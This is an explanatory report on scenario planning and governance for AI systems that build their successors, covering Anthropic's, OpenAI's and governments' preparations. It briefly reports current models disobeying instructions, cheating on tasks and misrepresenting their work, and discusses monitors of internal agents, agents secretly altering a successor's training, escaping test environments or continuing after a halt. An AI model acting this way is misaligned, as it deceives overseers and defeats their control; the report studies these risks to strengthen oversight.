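# Scenario planning for recursive self-improvement and transformative AI in laboratories and governments

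## Scenario planning and the idea of AI that builds AI

Scenario planning means writing out or acting out possible futures to find out whether an organisation could cope with them. Armed forces, oil companies and health ministries have done it for decades. AI developers, governments, think tanks and academics now do it for advanced AI, and much of their work concerns the possibility that AI systems will take over designing better AI systems. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, intended to test plans rather than to predict what will happen.

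These scenarios centre on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Planners need to understand what these companies are automating, and how far that automation could go, before deciding which scenarios to rehearse.

### From assistant to successor

AI research runs in a loop. Researchers have an idea, write code, test it in small experiments and, if it works, use it to train the next model, which then helps with the code and experiments for the one after. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems run this loop with little or no human involvement, designing and training more capable successors that then do the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that writers use the phrase inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology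 that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for full automation. The narrower meaning is more useful for planning. The broader term "automated AI research" can then refer to AI systems doing AI research and engineering, whether or not people still direct the work.

The path to AI that builds AI has three stages. In the first, AI only assists, and a researcher decides what to try, asks a model for code and reads the output. In the second, AI does most of the research under human direction. The researcher sets a goal and a computing budget, and a team of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) proposes experiments, runs them and reports the results. In the third, AI builds its successor alone, and no person chooses the direction of research or judges whether the new model is fit to take over.

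The leading companies now use AI as more than an assistant in part of their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their research staff delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. By Anthropic's own count, AI completed 26 per cent of its research work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so they are well placed to know but also have an interest in the subject. They acknowledge that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

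The last step matters most for safety. Chan and colleagues argue that as people withdraw from the research, they lose both the chances to catch faults and the expertise to recognise them. A system with goals its developers did not intend could then pass those goals on to its successor. This is one route to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

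### Why the loop may speed up or fade

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when automated AI research produces better AI, which in turn speeds up the research. Chan and colleagues have in mind years of progress in months or less. Simple arithmetic shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

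Suppose that AI systems do all of a developer's research and take twelve months to double their own efficiency. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, which should speed up the next doubling, but the easy ideas are gone and the remaining ones should take longer to find. The next doubling will take less than twelve months only if the extra researchers more than make up for this. The figures below are invented.

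| Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Gain from doublings completed in four years |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter longer than the last | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 8-fold |
| as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16-fold |
| a fifth less time than the last | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 128-fold |

In the bottom row, the months never add up to more than 60, however many doublings there are. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define an intelligence explosion more strictly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. No real system would do that, since chips, data or electricity would run short first, but the acceleration before then could still be very large.

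Economists summarize the balance between the two effects in one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1 and accelerates above it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial, and the historical data behind the estimates are thin.

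The estimates also assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough now to sustain acceleration. They multiply the progress that extra research effort buys, the research effort that extra AI capability adds, and the capability that extra efficiency yields. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set the first quantity at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

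Their best guess for recent progress is a 9 per cent productivity gain per index point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers credited AI with a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 index points between an early-2025 model and a recent one (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By this estimate, the loop exists but does not yet sustain itself. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. Chan and colleagues agree that AI research has not reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it.

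Several things could hold the loop back even if *r* is favourable. The most disputed is computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if research labour and computing power cannot substitute for each other, the loop dies out however many AI researchers a company can run. The evidence on whether they can is inconclusive. Uneven automation would have a similar effect. If a training process has two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. Delays could also limit the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement raises research productivity, and a large training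 run alone can take three months or more.

An intelligence explosion inside a company's data centres would not immediately change the world outside. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, while artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so a delay of decades is not guaranteed for AI.

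### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. A scenario describes what would follow if the event happened, however likely it is, and a plan specifies who would then do what, and under what authority. For example, Chan and colleagues cite some tentative forecasts, based on extrapolation, that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A scenario might begin in June 2028 with a developer telling the US government that its agents have finished in a week a project its staff had scheduled for the autumn, and that it intends to let them train the next model. The plan would name the official who receives this notice, the information the company must hand over, and the law under which anyone could order a halt.

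Forecasts of advanced AI are a poor foundation for a plan by themselves. In one survey of AI researchers the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, a gap of 69 years between two questions that sound much alike. Sarma and colleagues add that even a good forecast may not help: a 20 per cent chance of some event tells an official nothing about whether a given policy would change the odds. They would have governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. (Language models drafted most of the text of that report and researchers checked it, so its value lies in its synthesis of other people's work.)

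Planners connect scenarios to plans through triggers, which are observable events or measurements, agreed in advance, that prompt a decision or a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first, but the second depends on figures that only AI companies hold. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report.

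The case for settling such things early is that events could move very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a thought experiment in which the technology and politics of the last hundred years happen in ten. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People, parliamentary calendars and public consultations do not speed up along with machines. A government that had to work out its legal powers during such a crisis might well still be doing so when the crisis ended.

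### Two ways to rehearse a future

The older format is the written scenario set. Analysts start from a decision and list the uncertainties that bear on it. They pick the few that matter most and are hardest to predict, often just two, and combine the possible answers. For advanced AI, one question might be whether automated research accelerates or fades, and another whether one company holds the lead or many share it. Two answers to each question give four worlds. For each world, the analysts write a narrative explaining how it came about and what life in it is like. Then they look for signposts, which are early signs that events are heading towards one world rather than another. A government can test its existing policies against all four worlds to see which policies fail in every world and which fail in only one.

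The scenarios depend mostly on which uncertainties the analysts choose, and it is easy to choose badly. Anything they leave out stays the same in every scenario. A vivid narrative also tends to seem more likely than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

In a tabletop exercise, facilitators give each player a role, such as national security adviser or head of an AI company, and describe an opening situation. The players discuss it and decide what to do. The facilitators then give them an inject, which is new information that forces another decision, such as a leaked memo or a report that a rival state has stolen a model. After several rounds, everyone steps out of role for a debrief, and the organisers write an after-action report on what the players did and what should change as a result.

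Written scenarios and games can be instructive even though their futures are invented, because both are good at finding faults that already exist. A player orders the shutdown of a data centre, and nobody at the table can name a law that allows it. Another asks how much of a company's research AI now does and learns that no agency collects the figure. Players also discover that they have been assuming different things. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Writing a set of scenarios can bring out such disagreements among the writers, but a game is better at exposing a missing legal power or telephone number because somebody tries to use it.

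Neither scenarios nor games produce probabilities. Four scenarios do not each have a one-in-four chance, and if six out of ten groups of players end up at war, the reason may be the opening situation and the events the organizers introduced during play rather than how likely war is in reality. Games are also weak evidence of how real leaders will behave, because the players are often stand-ins, they have only an afternoon, and nobody dies or loses office as a result of their decisions. In exercises about AI, somebody also has to decide what the AI systems do, so the players end up responding to that person's theory of AI.

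### The British pandemic exercises

A well-run exercise can also find the right faults and change very little. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, concluded that the United Kingdom was ill prepared for the pandemic, although it had rehearsed epidemics for years and many people at home and abroad thought it among the best-prepared countries in the world in 2019. Exercise Shipshape, in June 2003, followed the country's first confirmed case of SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. It highlighted contact tracing and quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the need for a strategy for care homes. Seventeen years later the country had no adequate system that it could scale up to test, trace and isolate. Exercise Goliath, held in Northern Ireland in December 2003, found that more discussion was needed of how to prevent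 the initial spread of a virus. Hallett found that the government had still given prevention too little thought in its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza.

The final report on Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a deadly influenza in 2016, was blunter, judging British preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* reports that the inquiry later heard central government had kept the lessons secret from local government, although many of the services a pandemic strains are local. The inquiry proposed a largely administrative remedy, which Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* summarises. It recommended that each government publish its findings within three months of an exercise and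 an action plan within six, and keep both in a single archive open to everyone who works on emergencies.

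## Anthropic's three futures and its question about a fire drill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published scenarios for an intelligence explosion and asked how one might hold a drill for it. No account of a drill has followed, so its planning is less advanced than the British government's was for epidemics. The scenarios and the question both come from the Anthropic Institute, a research unit led by the company's co-founder Jack Clark that uses information from inside the company to study AI's effects on society. The Institute published its research agenda on 7 May 2026. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, followed four weeks later and describes three possible futures.

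### The three futures

Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. They report that in engineering, people now give Claude a goal and let it find the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified. It remains much weaker at deciding what is worth doing, and the three futures differ mainly in what happens to that weakness.

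In the first future the trend stalls. More data and computing power may never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then require a new idea as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind all current frontier models. Progress could also stall if chip factories and power grids cannot expand fast enough. Existing models would still keep changing the economy. Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview model, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, so that defenders now struggle to patch vulnerabilities rather than to find them. Favaro and Clark think a stall unlikely, because no trend they can measure has slowed yet. Of the three futures, this one would give governments the most time.

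In the second future, AI does most of the development while people still set its direction and judge the results. The gains compound until a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same gains would help a government that wanted to watch its whole population or tailor propaganda to each citizen. Favaro and Clark think this second future is probably the one we are heading toward. Uneven automation again limits progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude produces code faster than staff can review it.

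Amdahl's law also gives a rough check on those multiples. If people still do a fraction *h* of the original work and machines do the rest instantly, the work goes at most 1/*h* times faster. Favaro and Clark put direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent, the work can go at most 20 times faster. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the human share has to shrink to 1 per cent, and for them to do the work of 100,000, it has to shrink to 0.1 per cent. The upper end of the second future is therefore very close to the third.

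In the third future, AI systems acquire the missing judgement and build their own successors. People move into oversight and verification, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. Favaro and Clark are least certain here about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intended. The models might solve it, or recognise that they should stop if they could not. The rare faults in today's models could also compound from one generation to the next until people lose control, and developers might lack the tools to tell which was happening. Much outside the data centres would still move at its old pace, since it takes decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

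The essay contains no probabilities and no date for the third future. A month earlier, however, Clark had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was more than 60 per cent. On that timetable, the second future looks more like a stage leading to the third than an alternative to it.

Favaro and Clark write that what happens next depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does, but their three futures vary only the trend. None describes a world in which developers agree to slow down, or in which some countries slow down and others do not. A government could use these scenarios to consider how much time it has, but not to test the policy on pausing that the essay goes on to recommend.

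### The evidence from inside the company

Favaro and Clark base their ranking of the futures largely on Anthropic's own records. The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts the lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, and it is probably too low, because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. But the share of lines is a poor measure of speed. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median reported gain was fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

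Anthropic runs a more controlled test with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test is useful for comparing models because they all get the same task, but the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contained, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven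 months before, although nobody had measured that.

Speeding up a given piece of code involves no choice of goal, so to test judgement Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

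The company makes clear that these were moments at which people had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time, which is some reassurance that the judge did not simply prefer Claude. As a rough calculation, if a fraction *d* of all research decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, Mythos Preview would win 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of them. That exceeds one half only when *d* is above two-thirds, and a working researcher is unlikely to go wrong that often. With 129 cases, chance alone could also shift each score by eight or nine points either way. Anthropic calls the result only an early signal, which seems about right.

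In another experiment, Anthropic left more of the work to AI. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

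### How much research Claude leads, and how much faster it goes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September 2026. Its prototype index grades the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does, using internal work records that include Slack messages. The grades follow a scale by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. The 26 per cent that Anthropic reported for August is the share of work at level 4, up from less than 1 per cent in February.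 More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none had reached level 5.

Claude could lead far more of the research without speeding it up much, if people had handed over only work that was never the bottleneck. In its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that a study published in November by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because more chips, staff and money also speed up development.

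Outsiders cannot check how much of the doubling AI caused. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers significantly uncertain.

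METR had criticised an earlier judgement more bluntly. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. By then, most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. One of its objections, which bears directly on the second future, was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, well before it automated all of that research.

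### What a fire drill would have to test

In the Institute's agenda, Anthropic (2026) asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what kind of tabletop exercise "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments". The agenda is a list of research questions, so it contains no design for a drill, but readers can infer much of what one would need from its related questions about telemetry, points of intervention and crisis hotlines.

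Telemetry here means measurements of how fast AI research as a whole is moving, which might give early warning of recursive self-improvement. A drill would have to show whether the people in charge would notice an acceleration and agree on what it meant. Suppose the players first receive a monthly report showing that the share of research led by Claude has jumped from 26 to 60 per cent, while new models are arriving no faster than before. Some executives would see the start of an intelligence explosion, and others a quirk of the index. METR's uncertainty about the real evidence suggests that this disagreement would be realistic. The players should then have to brief the board and a government, so that the organisers can compare what each was told with what the company knew.

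The drill could also test whether people would catch a fault in the agents' work. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before it goes ahead, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach staff. Organisers could plant a transcript in which an agent quietly alters the training of its successor, and see whether it was among the 50.

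The Institute also asks what could slow an intelligence explosion once it had begun, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. If computing power sets the pace in the third future, the obvious way to slow it is to take chips away from the agents doing the research. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Facilitators might tell the company's leaders to raise that to 60 per cent by the evening and see who objects, but discussion alone cannot show whether the engineers could do it. In a fire drill people walk down the actual stairs, and the equivalent here would be to halt a large group of working agents and record how long it takes, what breaks and whether any of them carry on.

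The hard part for the board is information. The Institute developed its agenda with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for the long-term benefit of humanity. In a drill, the chief executive might argue for carrying on because a rival is two months behind. The directors and trustees would have to find out whether they could overrule him, and whether they would dare to when his own staff had selected the evidence. Government players would need to know which law let them order a halt, and a company should practise receiving such an order as well as asking for one. Goldstein notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models.

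The Institute's model for crisis communication is the Cold War hotline between the White House and the Kremlin, but it says an AI hotline might instead connect a company to a state, or two companies. Clark told Axios that rival nations had found ways to talk about a technology that threatened the human race and would have to do so again. A drill could include a call on such a hotline, which would show whether the person who answers has the authority to promise anything, and how a company that promises to stop could prove within hours that it had.

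By early November 2026 there was no public sign that Anthropic had designed or run such a drill, though it may have done so privately. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gaming out the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. Anthropic declined to comment. Rehearsing how Congress would react to a cyberattack does not test whether leaders would recognise an intelligence explosion at their own company.

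### What Anthropic would be bound to do

Anthropic has publicly committed to very little. It would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and "expects" that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheated might gain the lead. They also write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose answers. The Institute does undertake to research how a pause could work, bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and publish the results.

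Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safety measures. According to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), the policy's central promise was never to train a system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, says the old policy meant that the company would stop building its tools if it thought it could no longer control them. Anthropic then dropped the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models alone while competitors continued. The new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

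Kaplan's argument has some force. Favaro and Clark make the same point in June, that a pause by one company would change little except who is in front. But in the third future, a developer might find that it could no longer vouch for its next model. The old policy provided a response to that, while under the new one the response depends partly on what competitors do. The AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin presses this point in an exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A recursive loop would run on models in use inside the company, and Calvin also complains that a second Anthropic document, its "frontier compliance framework", contains no binding provisions on them.

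Anthropic now wants outsiders to play a larger role. In its September post, it says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its metrics. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that automated research could amplify other dangers, including loss of control, and that governments must do more because transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Embedded evaluators would make it much harder for an acceleration to pass unnoticed, but they would have no power to stop one, and the METR redactions make it unclear how much they could tell the public.

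### Self-serving or too mild

The essay appeared a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and in the month the company became the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. Nolan reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would slow its rivals, a charge it rejects. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see the warnings, along with Anthropic's defence contracts and policy advocacy, as part of a longer effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a milder view from the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

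Anthropic's sincerity is hard to judge from outside, though Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought after years of covering the industry that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The company's figures need checking whatever its motive, because a company with shares to sell gains from figures that show its product doing its own engineers' work. Some of what Anthropic published weakens the sales pitch, notably the result that its models usually lost to researchers who were on the right track. When Axios called the agenda partly a "positioning play", Clark replied that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story". He added, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company wanted lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they began to hear about it in earnest.

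Mint's opinion piece *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why anyone would be safer if an intelligence explosion started at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark argue that if one developer stopped alone, the least cautious developers might catch up. It does not follow that the most cautious developer could control what it built by getting there first. The same article quotes Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, who doubts there will be an explosion at all and expects bottlenecks that take years to clear. His view is close to the first future, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

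Goldstein thinks Anthropic is right to sound the alarm, but that its essay understates both the dangers and the obstacles to controlling them. The essay does not discuss new biological weapons or AI systems that communicate in ways people cannot follow, and the word "China" never appears. Omitting China weakens a proposal that depends on developers in several countries stopping together. Some of Goldstein's own additions go too far. For example, he expects the time between innovations to shrink from months to seconds, which ignores how long training runs take and the limit that Favaro and Clark expect computing power to set.

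Amodei has answered the charge of doing too little, though in reply to Calvin rather than Goldstein. He listed sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53 (a Californian AI safety law), aggressively filtering biological queries and delaying the release of Mythos. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. However, the delay is a poor guide to the third future, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but its researchers already had the model in March, when they credited it with quadrupling their output.

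## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: private exercises and published pathways

Most of what outsiders know about exercises inside AI companies comes from one Axios story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published on 9 October 2026. Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises of some kind. Curi does not name Google DeepMind, whose researchers have published a long technical study of how AI might go from human level to far beyond it.

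### The day after

The executives assume a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. It might begin when a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's test environment, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Some security professionals think the worst warnings are overblown. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who called Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

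The planning is mostly about politics. The executives assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down but then struggle to do so. Many members of Congress know little about AI, and the economy now depends heavily on data-centre construction. Open-weight models also can't be recalled, because people have already downloaded the files. According to Curi, the companies are mainly racing to educate members of Congress. They think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. Current proposals range from a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a compulsory kill switch, which has support in both parties and some support in the industry.

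This is sensible planning for a lobbyist, since legislatures pass laws after disasters that they would not pass before. But it starts after the worst is over. An exercise about the event itself would test who notices the swarm, who can switch it off, and whom the company calls at the bank or the power station. Curi does not indicate whether the companies also rehearse that.

OpenAI's statement leaves the question open. A spokesperson said that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. That sounds like a tabletop exercise, but the spokesperson did not confirm that a political revolt was among the scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has disclosed:

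- who plays, and whether directors, officials or outsiders ever join in
- how often the exercises take place
- which scenarios the players face, and whether any involves recursive self-improvement
- what the players got wrong
- what anyone changed as a result

No frontier developer appears to have published an after-action report on an exercise. METR has investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that was a real incident. In September OpenAI did not yet have a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, adding that OpenAI was not alone. A company without such a policy is unlikely to volunteer the failures it finds in exercises.

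Companies have good reason to keep some of this private, because a frank account of their weak points would also help attackers. But a company could leave out the technical details and still list the faults it found and when it fixed each one. The British Covid inquiry asked governments for much the same.

### Altman's three endgames

A few days after the Axios story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff three ways the race for superintelligence might end. The account is second-hand. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported it first, and other outlets have retold it with small differences. The fullest retelling is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, written for a Chinese financial news site.

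Altman reportedly favours an international agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He and two colleagues proposed such a body in May 2023. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, and track the use of computing power and energy. The agency would depend on every country that builds frontier models cooperating, including China.

Another endgame is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who suggested something similar about ten years ago. The main developers would merge, or pool their output, in an organisation like the European physics laboratory CERN, which would supply new models to the member countries.

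In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer achieves recursive self-improvement first and uses its new wealth to deprive all the others of computing power. In Altman's words, it would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He had included the plan for completeness, but some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to people there.

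Anthropic's three futures differ in how far automation goes, while Altman's endgames differ in who controls the result, so a planner could usefully combine them. For example, an international agency has its best chance if progress stalls, because such bodies take years to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. If AI systems were already building their own successors, negotiators might have only months.

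The endgames, however, are an incomplete set of scenarios. They include no world in which several companies achieve recursive self-improvement at about the same time and none can shut out the rest, although the leading developers are close rivals. They also don't explain how today's competition would give way to an agency or a merger. OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to promote. Altman reportedly also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors and, according to Inc. Russia, complained that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development and hardly any workable ones.

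A more modest body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, may come sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting it up and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents, but the founders disagree about whether it should run its own tests. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) calls it a reduced version of the Demis plan. The authority looks more like a private version of the agency, since its members would keep competing. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three biggest developers from smaller rivals.

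### What would oblige OpenAI to stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats, is the closest thing the company has published to a plan for recursive self-improvement. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by new generations of models arriving, for several months, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

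At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security controls. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As written, this is a firmer commitment than any Anthropic now makes. However, the same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may also have changed the thresholds since.

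The speed test could also give a late warning. If models improve at five times the 2024 pace for three months before anyone declares the threshold crossed, the company will already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. A timely halt would therefore depend on someone recognising the superhuman research agent before the speed test is met. Recognising it is a matter of judgement and a good subject for an exercise.

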